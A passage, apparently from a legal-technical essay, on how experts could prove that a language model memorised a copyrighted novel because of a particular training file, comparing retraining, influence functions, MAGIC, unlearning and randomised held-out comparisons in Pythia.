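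Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, using a model with about 1.5 billion weights. After they removed 1,000 sequences and retrained the model, it still completed 74.4% of them.

These percentages probably overstate how much of a novel would survive removal. Many of the sequences in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment were software licences and other boilerplate, and those in Liu and colleagues' experiment included genealogy pages that repeated the same sentences with a different surname. Text like this has many near-copies. When Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a few randomly chosen surviving sequences, they found near-copies of every one. Most pages of a novel have few or none, though a famous passage has more because people quote it with small errors and omissions.

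Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorisation. They generated passages of 100 tokens, flipped a coin to decide which to insert into the training data, and added altered versions of the inserted ones. They then trained four existing models further and measured how reliably a statistical test could tell the inserted passages from those they had held back. From this, they calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

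In the models for which Shilov and colleagues give figures, a version of a passage with 10% of its tokens replaced added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A version with half its tokens replaced still added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. On these figures, 300 quotations with one token in ten wrong would be equivalent to 180 to 195 exact copies, compared with three from the developer's passes over the book file. This calculation assumes that every extra copy adds as much as the one before, which is unlikely once the model has nearly memorised the passage. The statistical test can also detect memorisation too weak for the model to complete a passage, but Shilov and colleagues found that near-copies contributed to extraction in a similar way.

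Paraphrases written by three language models contributed much less to memorisation, between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and those that shared more wording with the original contributed more. For an exact passage, the family of copies therefore consists mainly of texts that repeat the author's words. A plot summary in a reviewer's own words could probably stay in the corpus without spoiling the experiment, but it would have to be removed if the claim were about a character or a plot.

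A passage can have thousands of near-copies in a training corpus. Shilov and colleagues looked at sequences that appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a large public corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Extrapolating from 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further near-copies that differed by no more than 14 edits. They had chosen heavily repeated text, so an ordinary page of a novel would have far fewer.

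A developer could also hide copies on purpose. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their models had almost certainly never seen and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, for instance by replacing about half the tokens at random. After fine-tuning on these versions, a model with only half a billion weights could complete one of the original texts word for word, although no version shared a long run of words with it. An expert who searches the corpus only for long exact matches would find nothing to remove, and might wrongly conclude that the model had created the passage by itself.

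### Who decides what to remove

Better search tools can find more copies, but researchers must still decide which ones to remove in the experiment. Bogen and colleagues call the choice of boundary difficult, "if not arbitrary", and use Spider-Man as an example. Removing the copyright owner's pictures leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything about comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would take out far too much.

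In a lawsuit the choice need not be arbitrary, because it depends on what the experiment is meant to prove:

| What a party wants to show | What to remove | Models that still complete the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Including the book file made a difference | The file | 78% |
| The passage came from the novel and not from independent creation | The file and all the quotations | 1% |
| The developer's unlawful copying made a difference | The file and any quotations the developer had no right to use | Depends on which quotations remain |

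An experiment to test for copying in fact should remove every copy of the passage, including lawful ones. A model that learned the novelist's words from a licensed quotation did not create them independently.

The but-for test removes only the defendant's wrongful conduct, so to test the effect of unlawful copying, the experiment should leave lawful copies in place. Somebody then has to decide which copies were lawful. A reviewer's quotation of the passage may be fair use, but that does not automatically make it fair for an AI developer to copy the review. A licence from the novelist to a newspaper may not cover training either. These legal questions arise for each source, and with thousands of web pages the parties would probably have to argue about categories of pages instead of individual ones.

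Suppose the court finds that the developer was entitled to use all the quotations. The lawful comparison then leaves them in the corpus, the passage still appears 78% of the time, and the file fails the but-for test. If the court follows section 27, the novelist can still establish factual causation, because that section applies even when the other sufficient cause is innocent. If the court applies only the but-for test, or treats lawful quotations like the natural fire in *Kingston*, the developer wins on factual causation. The four measured rates are the same under either rule, so the court would have to choose its rule before it could tell the experts which models to compare.

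## Estimating a work's influence without retraining

Measuring the four rates in the last example would take dozens of training runs, and a developer may not be able to afford even one more run of a large model. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate the results of retraining from an existing model. The best-known tool is the influence function. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects an estimate, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

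### Deriving the influence function

Suppose there are n training texts. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on a text z when the model's weights are θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n texts. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that make R as small as possible. Now give the book file slightly more importance by adding a small multiple, ε, of its loss:

R(θ) + ε L(file, θ)

Each text already counts for 1/n in the average, so removing the file means setting ε to −1/n. Koh and Liang's derivation then goes as follows:

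1. At the lowest point of a smooth function, the slope is zero. The new best weights, θ_ε, therefore satisfy ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(file, θ_ε) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight.
2. If ε is tiny, the new weights differ from the old ones by only a small amount, Δ. The slope of R was zero at the old weights, so at the new ones it is about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how fast the slope changes in each direction.
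3. Putting this into the first equation gives HΔ + ε∇L(file, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(file, θ̂). This step ignores products of two small quantities.
4. Multiplying Δ by the gradient of the loss on the disputed passage, and setting ε to −1/n, gives the effect of removing the file:

change in loss on the passage ≈ (1/n) ∇L(passage)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(file)

A positive score means the model would have been less likely to produce the passage without the file. The score is high if training on the file and training on the passage would change the weights in the same direction, especially if the other training texts only weakly constrain the weights in that direction.

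The formula can give the wrong answer, as a small example shows. If the data are the numbers 1, 2 and 9, and the model is a single number θ with the loss ½(z − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 4. At that point the gradient for the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian is 1. Under the formula, removing the 9 changes θ by (1/3) × (−5) = −5/3, to about 2.33. The correct value is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

The estimated change is in the right direction but only two-thirds of the right size. If the 9 has extra weight ε, the best θ is (4 + 9ε) ÷ (1 + ε), which traces a curve as ε varies. The influence function takes the slope of that curve where all three numbers count equally and extends it in a straight line. But the curve gets steeper as the 9 loses weight, because the same change in weight moves the mean further when there is less data.

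For the mean of n numbers, the estimated change is (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with a thousand numbers the error is only 0.1%. The error may not be negligible for one book among millions, because the book file, though a tiny part of the corpus, may be most of what the model has to learn a passage from.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point, the estimates matched closely for the 500 most influential of 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. In the neural network test, however, they removed each image and continued training from the finished weights instead of training from scratch.

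### Making the formula work for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using algorithms that approximate H⁻¹∇L(passage) step by step. Scoring each training text then takes only one gradient and one multiplication, but the approximation can be very slow.

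Large models also stop training before they reach a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and the derivation no longer holds. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the usual fix, which is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and add a small constant, λ, along its diagonal. This constant, known as damping, stabilises the calculation by discouraging large changes in the weights.

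Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) makes the matrix small enough to handle. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each. A refinement, EK-FAC, corrects K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in each direction.

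In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was usually spread over many training texts, which suggests that the models' typical outputs did not come from memorising a handful of them. Influence also fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases. But they analysed only some of each network's layers and searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts. They did not check the scores against retraining.

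TRAK, one of the methods that did moderately well on the music models, instead saves space by multiplying each text's gradient by a table of random numbers, which turns a list of billions of entries into a much shorter one. This random projection roughly preserves how well two gradients line up, so the short lists can replace the long ones. TRAK then averages its scores over several trained models or saved checkpoints.

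### Datamodels, SOURCE and MAGIC

Datamodels, by contrast, estimate influence through large-scale retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did, and record each model's loss on the passage. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this loss by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each training item included. Many authors can share the cost of retraining by using the same models, but the models must still be trained.

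A third family of methods traces a text's effect through to the end of training. This is possible in principle because the text changes the weights in one update, and that change alters every later update. SOURCE approximates the effect by dividing the training run into segments and treating the curvature within each as constant. Zhu and Cangelosi report that SOURCE is more accurate than ordinary influence functions when training has several stages or stops early.

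In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the derivative exactly. Their software first works out how the loss on the passage depends on the final weights. It then goes back through training one step at a time, calculating how much each text in the batch and the weights before that step affected the loss. Adding up a text's contributions over the whole run gives its influence. The method does not assume that training reached a minimum, and the result applies to one particular seed.

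MAGIC still extends a straight line from the derivative, so it can make the same kind of error as in the example with the 9. It also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a text's weight must not make the derivative change abruptly. Ordinary training often isn't smooth, so the developer may have to modify the procedure. If so, the result describes a slightly different model from the one in dispute.

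MAGIC also requires a lot of computation, which Ilyas and Engstrom put at three to five times that of training the model for each passage. If the lawsuit concerns one known book file, retraining once from the same seed without the file takes less computation and shows the file's actual effect instead of an estimate. MAGIC is more useful when nobody knows which of millions of texts mattered, because a single calculation scores them all.

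### Checking the estimates against retraining

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Deng and colleagues used for music. It is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the results of retraining with random subsets of the data removed. Each removed subset is often 1% of the total.

MAGIC scores much higher on this test than the older methods. Ilyas and Engstrom report that, for an image classifier with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, retrained 300 models per setting to check MAGIC again. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested it on language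 models they had trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

| Model | Number of weights | Part of training that MAGIC covered | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 10 million | Whole run | 0.91 |
| GPT-2-style language model (Chen and colleagues) | 92 million | Fine-tuning only | 0.995 |
| Gemma-2B language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | About 2 billion | Fine-tuning only | 0.97 |
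| GPT-2-style language model (Lee and colleagues) | 152 million | Stretches of 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2-style language model (Lee and colleagues) | 86 million | Whole run of 30,518 steps | 0.17 to 0.22 |

The last row is the closest to a copyright case about a language model, and its scores are by far the worst. The derivative grew by about half a per cent with each step the software went back. Over 30,000 steps this growth compounds to a number too large for the software to store, and 45% of the scores were unusable. Lee and colleagues then capped the derivative, which made all the scores finite but hardly better than guessing. Large commercial models often train for many more steps than this, so the scores above 0.9 are mostly relevant to claims about fine-tuning data.

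A high LDS would not settle the but-for test. It measures how well a method ranks the effects of removing random collections of texts, while a court needs to know whether removing one chosen file would stop the model from completing the passage. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also point out in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) that the score cannot show how accurate a method is for a particular trained model. The tests of MAGIC mostly avoid this last problem by keeping the seed fixed.

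### The question that influence functions answer

The main objection to ordinary influence functions comes from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* by Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022). They trained five kinds of neural network to classify images of digits, then retrained each from scratch 20 times, leaving out a different random image each time. The influence estimates were practically useless for predicting the results of retraining, with rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.12.

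Bae and colleagues divide the discrepancy into five parts:

- The formula starts from the finished weights, while retraining starts from fresh ones and may end up somewhere quite different.
- Damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones.
- The formula assumes that training had reached a minimum, when it had usually stopped earlier.
- It replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the example with the 9.
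- The software solves the equations only approximately.

They found that the first three account for most of the discrepancy. Those three are not errors in the calculation, because they come from the calculation having a different target. Bae and colleagues call this target the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimises:

average change in the model's predictions on the training texts − (1/n) × loss on the removed text + (λ/2) × (distance from the finished weights)²

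The PBRF measures how the finished model would do on the passage if it were adjusted to do worse on the book file, while keeping its other predictions and its weights as close as possible to what they were. Influence functions approximate the PBRF fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.99 for the same five networks.

Later researchers have mostly accepted this account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a more realistic basis. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped version as the exact influence for the PBRF, not an approximation to retraining. The objection also explains why Koh and Liang got a correlation of 0.86 with a neural network. They continued training from the finished weights, which is much closer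 to the PBRF.

A court applying the but-for test should not accept the PBRF as a substitute for retraining. Without the defendant's act, the developer would have trained a model without the file, and the law does not require that model to resemble the one in the case. The PBRF instead starts with the model that was trained with the file and modifies it.

The difference could easily decide the invented case. In its first version, the passage appeared in 80% of runs with the file and 30% without it, because the quotations alone were usually not enough for the model to memorise the passage. But the finished model has already memorised the passage, so it also predicts the quotations almost perfectly. The PBRF penalises any change to those predictions. It could therefore show that the model hardly depends on the file, even though most models trained without the file would not have memorised the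 passage.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is still good enough for many practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled training data. In litigation, it could similarly help an expert choose which texts to test by retraining, though a low score would be a poor reason to exclude a text.

### Why memorised passages get low scores

As Chang and colleagues suspected in their work on tracing facts, a text the model has learned very well has a loss near zero and therefore a tiny gradient. A calculation for a single token shows how badly this can distort an estimate of influence. Suppose that one weight controls the token's probability, that only the book file trains that weight, and that training raises the probability from 10% to 99%.

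Without the file, the token's probability would have stayed at 10%, so the loss would be 2.30 instead of 0.01. The influence formula, with the Gauss-Newton matrix and no damping, predicts that the loss rises by only about 0.01, lowering the probability from 99% to 98%. The true increase is more than 200 times as large. Over fifty such tokens, the formula predicts that the chance of an exact copy under sampling falls from 60% to about 37%, and that greedy decoding still produces the whole passage. The true chance under sampling without the file is one in 10⁵⁰.

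Damping would make the estimate even smaller. MAGIC computes the derivative exactly but would give almost the same answer as the plain formula, because a derivative measures only the effect of slightly changing the file's weight, which makes very little difference once the model has memorised a token. An expert could repeat the calculation with the file at half weight, a quarter and so on down to zero, but each weight would need a new training run.

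This bias favours the developer. The error may be smaller in real models than in this example, because real models share weights between many tokens. A text that the model has only partly memorised can still get a high score. But if the model reproduces a passage perfectly, a low influence score is almost no evidence that the file was unnecessary.

### Effects smaller than the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat a training item's influence as a random quantity, with a mean and a variance across seeds. This variation would be a problem even if the estimates of influence were perfect. Nguyen and colleagues trained small image classifiers with and without individual images, varied the seeds, and tested whether each image's effect stood out from the variation.

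For most pairs of training and test images, the training image's effect could not be distinguished from noise. With 500 photographs and different starting weights, the average p-value (the chance of seeing so large an effect if the image had none) was 0.69. With 150 images of digits, it was 0.33. Keeping the starting weights fixed and changing only the order of the digits lowered it to 0.025, so much of the noise in that test came from the starting weights.

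The problem should be less serious for a distinctive passage than for an ordinary image, since the model can learn the passage from few other items in the corpus. Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs with a consistent effect across seeds, and recommend using attribution methods only for those. A passage that appears in 80% of runs with the file and 30% of runs without it would be one of them, but a passage that thousands of websites quote probably would not.

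Noise also limits what an expert can learn from a replica of the developer's model. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers, and the correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09. An accurate ranking of individual texts for one run is therefore almost useless for predicting their ranking in another.

### Groups, averages and distributions

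One response is to measure the influence of groups of texts instead of single ones. The effect of a whole book, or of everything by one author, is more likely to be distinguishable from noise. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024), which cites the copyright lawsuits over image generators as a motive, estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' effects. Lee and colleagues found that patterns for whole categories of training text were similar across runs, unlike those for individual blocks.

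But adding up individual effects gives wrong answers in the cases of overdetermination that make groups necessary. In the example with 300 quotations, removing either the file or the quotations lowered the rate from 80% to 78%. Adding the two effects predicts a rate of 76% with both removed, but the actual rate was 1%. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, warns that tests with random removals may miss this problem because they seldom remove many closely related texts at once. A method could therefore have an LDS close to 1 and still fail in these cases.

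Lee and colleagues taught a model arithmetic partly through worked examples. Some of these examples had large positive influence scores and others large negative ones, so their average was close to zero. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of text at random. The scores covered 100 training steps and the deletion covered eight passes over the data, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, anyone relying on the average score would have concluded that the worked examples did not matter.

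Another reply is to average over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom note that if a method can predict what each model would have done, averaging its predictions over many seeds gives the effect on a typical model. This is sound, but for one file it takes more compute than retraining. Running MAGIC on 20 seeds would take as much compute as 60 to 100 training runs, while training 20 models with the file and 20 without it takes 40 runs.

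Distributional attribution estimates how removing a text changes the distribution of results across seeds, not only their average. This is closer to what a court needs, because the two rates behind the probability of necessity can't be calculated from an average loss. The same average could come from models that all partly memorised the passage, or from a mixture of models that memorised it fully and models that didn't memorise it at all.

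Gunn proposes a method for cases where an artist suspects that a model's output derives from their work and wants to know how likely that output would have been without it. During training, the developer would calculate how the model responds to random combinations of small changes in the data, including the higher-order terms that a linear approximation omits. The developer could later use these records to predict the effect of deleting a chosen set of texts. The extra computing and storage grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the size of the error, so an error of 0.1 would mean storing the equivalent of roughly a hundred models or more.

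Gunn proves that the predictions are accurate if training is stable, meaning roughly that the output does not depend too sharply on small changes in the data. So far the evidence for this assumption comes from small experiments on microgpt, a minimal language model. Memorisation may be the hardest case for the assumption, since a passage that disappears from the output when one file is removed is by definition sensitive to a small change in the data. The developer would also have to make the records during the original training run, so the method does not help with models that already exist.

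### Unlearning as a substitute for retraining

A developer could try to make a model without the file by adjusting the finished model's weights, rather than predicting what such a model would do. This is called approximate unlearning. For example, the developer might train the model to do worse on the book file while continuing to train it on other texts. If the adjusted model no longer completed the passage, the author would argue that the file had been the cause.

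This procedure is close to the PBRF and has the same weakness, because it begins with a model that has already learned from the file. It can also err in either direction. If it leaves traces of the file in the weights, the passage may survive and the file will seem unnecessary for memorisation. If it suppresses the passage, the passage will disappear even when the web quotations alone would have been enough for the model to memorise it. The result could therefore depend on which party's expert chose the settings.

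An audit can detect some of these failures. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes one in which the auditor trains many models on random selections of data batches and then unlearns those batches. The auditor records how the resulting models score on each batch, then uses these scores to guess which batches a new model had trained on before unlearning. If the guesses are no better than chance, the audit has detected no remaining trace of the batches.

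Passing such an audit would be useful evidence, but it would not show that the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one, because a procedure that made every model produce gibberish would also pass. To show that, the expert would have to compare the unlearned models with at least some models trained without the file. The audit itself also requires many training runs, so unlearning saves computation compared with retraining only if somebody has already tested the same procedure on similar models and similar texts.

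### Comparing the methods

Most of these methods need the training texts and access to the model's inner workings, which an author will not have without the developer's cooperation or a court order. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested what an outsider could do with the training data but not the model. An outsider who knew the type of network could train a substitute and get useful scores. A substitute of the wrong type did not work, even when the outsider could query the original. Untrained models also gave somewhat informative scores, which suggests that the scores partly reflect similarity between texts and not only what the model learned.

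*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studied methods that follow the training run, though not MAGIC, and found that the largest errors came from mismatches with the real training configuration. Another part of the error depended on the learning rate and the length of the run. An expert would therefore need the developer's exact training settings as well as the model's weights.

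The table compares the methods with retraining. "Corpus" means the training texts, and costs are for one passage unless the table says otherwise.

| Method | Comparison it makes | Access needed | Cost | Measured accuracy | Memorised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | A model trained without the file | Corpus, settings, computing power | One training run per seed | The standard for the others | Yes, with enough seeds |
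| Influence function with EK-FAC | The finished model, adjusted to do worse on the file (PBRF) | Corpus, weights | One curvature estimate, then a gradient for each text searched | Matches the PBRF well on small networks; near chance against retraining on Gemma-2B | Poorly; scores can be near zero |
| TRAK | An average model without the file, by linear approximation | Corpus, several trained models or checkpoints | A gradient for each text and checkpoint | LDS of 0.30 to 0.37 on music models; near chance on Gemma-2B | Poorly, for the same reason |
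| Datamodels | An average model trained on a random subset | Corpus, settings, computing power | Many training runs, shared between passages | Depends on the number of runs | For a single source; not for interchangeable copies |
| SOURCE | A model trained without the file, by approximate tracing | Corpus, settings, several checkpoints | Curvature estimates for each segment of training | Better than ordinary influence functions after early stopping or several training stages | Probably poorly, because it also relies on a derivative |
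| MAGIC | This model, from the same seed, with the file counted slightly less | Corpus, settings, a repeatable and smooth training run | Three to five times the cost of training | LDS of 0.97 to 0.995 for fine-tuning; about 0.2 for a full language-model run | Poorly once the model has fully memorised the passage |
| Gunn's method | This model, from the same seed, without the file | Records made during training | Roughly 1/ε² times the cost of training, shared between passages | Stability tested only on a minimal model | Unknown; memorisation may break its main assumption |
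| Approximate unlearning | The finished model after an attempt to remove the file's effect | Weights, the file, usually some of the corpus | Usually far less than training, but an audit needs many runs | Varies with the procedure; needs retrained models as a check | Unreliable; may suppress the passage or leave traces |

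## Randomised comparisons within a single training run

Retraining and influence functions both compare the finished model with another model, real or estimated. An approach that needs less computation compares how well the finished model predicts different texts. If some texts were randomly included in the training data and similar ones were left out, an expert can measure how much better the model predicts the included texts, without retraining.

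### Why random assignment works

Suppose a developer has 2,000 novels and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to train on it. The model has two possible losses on each novel, one if it trains on the novel and one if it doesn't. The effect of training on a novel is the difference between the two losses, but nobody can observe both in the same model.

Coin tosses get around this because they have nothing to do with how famous or predictable a novel is. The novels in the training data and those outside it should therefore be alike on average, apart from the training. The average loss on the held-out novels is an unbiased estimate of what the average loss on the others would have been without training:

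average effect ≈ average loss on held-out novels − average loss on included novels

The tosses may still put more of the predictable novels on one side by chance. With about a thousand novels on each side, the resulting error is usually small, and a statistician can calculate its likely size. If the developer had instead chosen the bestsellers, an expert could not tell whether the model predicted them well because it had trained on them or because the web is full of quotations from them.

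The comparison also assumes that training on one text doesn't affect how well the model memorises another. If web pages quote a held-out novel at length, the model may memorise those parts anyway, which would shrink the measured effect. The comparison then measures the effect of adding one file to a corpus that already contains parts of the novel, not the effect of removing all the novelist's words.

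### Held-out documents in the Pile

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on Pythia, a family of language models with public weights and training data. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, combines 22 datasets, including Wikipedia, court opinions and a collection of books called Books3. The Pile's creators gave more weight to the datasets they thought best, so some, such as Wikipedia, appeared up to three times. They also set aside a random part of the Pile as a test set, which Pythia was not trained on.

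For each dataset, Wei and colleagues took up to 1,000 documents from the training set and up to 1,000 from the test set, and ran them through the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. They used four measures of memorisation. One was the ordinary loss, and another, Min-K%, was the average loss on the 20% of tokens that the model found hardest to predict. For the other two, they gave the model 40 tokens and checked how many of the next ten it predicted correctly, and whether it got all ten. They then fitted this equation to each dataset:

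memorisation = α + β × (1 if the document was in training, 0 if not) + error

Here α is the average for held-out documents, and β is the difference that inclusion makes. The table gives the Min-K% results for seven of the datasets. A negative difference means the model predicted the included documents better.

| Dataset | Held-out documents | Included documents | Difference (β) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
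| Books3 | 5.34 | 5.23 | −0.10 | −0.34 to 0.13 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 5.63 | 5.45 | −0.18 | −0.45 to 0.09 |
| Wikipedia | 5.40 | 5.38 | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.10 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 4.73 | 4.78 | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.63 | 6.50 | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.02 |
| Hacker News | 7.11 | 7.04 | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.01 |
| Enron emails | 5.82 | 5.37 | −0.45 | −0.62 to −0.28 |

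The interval excludes zero for only three of the 22 datasets, and chance alone would produce about one such result. Only the Enron result remains significant after correcting for the number of tests. For Books3, a typical hard token had a probability of about 0.53% if the book was in training and 0.48% if it was not. The other three measures also differed little between included and held-out documents. Wei and colleagues conclude that upweighting a document did not substantially affect how well Pythia memorised it.

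Inclusion probably had some effect. The difference is negative in 18 of the 22 datasets, which would happen less than once in 400 times if inclusion had no effect. But the effect is far too small to make a model complete a passage.

### What the Pythia result leaves open

Wei and colleagues compared including a document with leaving it out, although they describe their result as the effect of upweighting. A Wikipedia article in the training set had a weight of up to three, and one in the test set had a weight of zero. The developer in the invented example made three passes over its books, and a court might ask whether one pass would have avoided the memorisation. The Pythia study doesn't directly show this because it has no documents from the same dataset with a weight of one.

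It does give an indirect answer for a single document. If training on three copies has almost no average effect compared with training on none, it is unlikely to have a large one compared with training on one. But the decision to upweight applied to all of Wikipedia. Even the model tested on the held-out articles had trained repeatedly on the rest of Wikipedia, so the comparison cannot measure the full effect of that decision.

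The measurements are also poorly suited to novels. Wei and colleagues scored only the first 256 tokens of each document, which in a book may be little more than the title page, the copyright notice and the opening paragraphs. Their test of exact completion required only ten tokens to match, rather than the usual fifty.

The most serious problem for an individual author is that an average can hide a few heavily memorised books. Suppose training reduced the Min-K% score to zero for some books in Books3 and had no effect on the rest. The interval in the table would allow about 6% of the books to be affected in this way. Cooper and colleagues found this kind of unevenness between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. A developer could therefore present an accurate average effect close to zero in a lawsuit over one of the heavily memorised books.

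### Simulating the removal of whole datasets

A class action might concern thousands of books, so Wei and colleagues also asked what would happen if the developer had left out an entire dataset. They could not use a random split for this, because every dataset was in the corpus. They relied instead on evidence that models predict a text better when the training data contains many similar texts.

They cut a 4.4% sample of the Pile into overlapping snippets of 50 tokens and used BM25, the search-engine formula, to count how many similar snippets, or neighbours, the average snippet from each dataset had. They then fitted a line through 22 points, one for each dataset, relating the average loss to the logarithm of the number of neighbours. To simulate removing a dataset, they subtracted the neighbours it had supplied to its own snippets and read off the new loss:

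predicted change in loss = slope × (log of remaining neighbours − log of all neighbours)

The slope is negative, so losing neighbours raises the predicted loss. If 10% of a dataset's neighbours come from the dataset itself, removing it lowers the logarithm by about 0.1. If 90% do, the logarithm falls by 2.3, and the predicted rise in loss is more than twenty times as large.

The predicted change was small for most datasets because other parts of the Pile supplied most of the neighbours. It was largest for FreeLaw and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles. Court opinions mostly resemble other court opinions, so removing FreeLaw would leave the model with few texts similar to them.

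This result is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the number of neighbours at random. Court opinions may be easy to predict because there are many of them in the Pile, or because judges use standard phrases and a fixed structure. If the phrases and structure are the reason, removing most of the opinions might change the loss much less than the line predicts. Twenty-two points are probably too few to separate these explanations.

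The method also predicts exact copying poorly. Across the datasets, the number of neighbours had a correlation of −0.68 with the loss but only 0.18 with exact completion, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Removing every novel from the corpus might barely change how well a model predicts fiction in general, yet stop it from reciting any particular novel. Wei and colleagues sensibly recommend simulated removals mainly for choosing which real retraining experiments to pay for.

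### Using the order of training

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), Lesci, Meister and colleagues found another source of randomness in Pythia. Its developers shuffled the corpus before training, so the model reached each text at a random point. They also saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps, so anyone can measure how well the model predicted a text before and after training on it.

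A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate memorisation, because, as Ghosh and colleagues noted, a model also gets better at predicting texts it never trains on. Lesci and colleagues correct for this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that subtracts the improvement on texts outside the training data:

effect = improvement on trained texts − improvement on held-out texts

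Suppose the loss on a batch falls from 3.00 just before the model trains on it to 2.70 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the loss on held-out texts falls from 3.05 to 2.85. The improvements are 0.30 and 0.20, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.10. Comparing only the later losses would give 0.15, because the trained texts were slightly easier to begin with. Such a difference in difficulty can arise even after a random split, for instance if the developer removes duplicates from the training set but not from the test set.

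The method assumes that, without training on the batch, the loss on it would have changed by the same amount as the loss on the held-out texts (parallel trends), and that training on a text has no effect on it beforehand (no anticipation). Both assumptions are reasonable for large groups of shuffled texts. Parallel trends would probably fail for one famous passage, because the model is also trained on quotations of it in other texts. Lesci and colleagues also designed the method for a single pass over the data, so it would not separate the effects of the three passes in the invented example.

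Lesci and colleagues followed about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones through the first pass over the training data, in Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. The models learned something from every group of batches when they trained on it, especially early on, when the learning rate was high. By the end of the pass, the effect of many groups was no longer detectable, and the last groups had the largest effect. Larger models memorised more and retained it longer, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. They suggest that developers put texts near the beginning of training if they do not want a model to memorise them.

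Earlier research on Pythia had not found that order mattered. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, treats the move from that null result to better methods as a good example of scientific progress, and says the later finding that order matters generalises across models. Order effects have also become useful as evidence of a model's origin. Kuditipudi (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another open family of models. In all but six, the probabilities the model assigned to training texts correlated with the original training order so strongly that the result would occur by chance less than about once in a hundred million times. Such evidence could help an author prove that one company's model derives from another's, but not that either model memorised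 a particular novel.

The average effect of order also has exceptions. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied sequences that the finished Pythia models could complete. About halfway through training, the 1-billion-weight model could already complete almost half of them. Some had appeared five times or fewer in the training data, and later training on other texts did little, on average, to erase them. So a developer could not safely assume that a model had forgotten a novel just because it appeared early in training.

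The same study shows why randomisation matters. By step 1,000, the model already predicted the rare memorised sequences better than similar sequences it never memorised. But a sequence that occurs five times at random over Pythia's 143,000 steps has only about a 3% chance of having appeared by then. Most of that early gap must come from something else, such as more predictable wording or near-copies elsewhere in the corpus. An expert who only compared memorised texts with other texts could mistake that gap for an effect of training on the memorised texts.

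### Evidence a developer could prepare in advance

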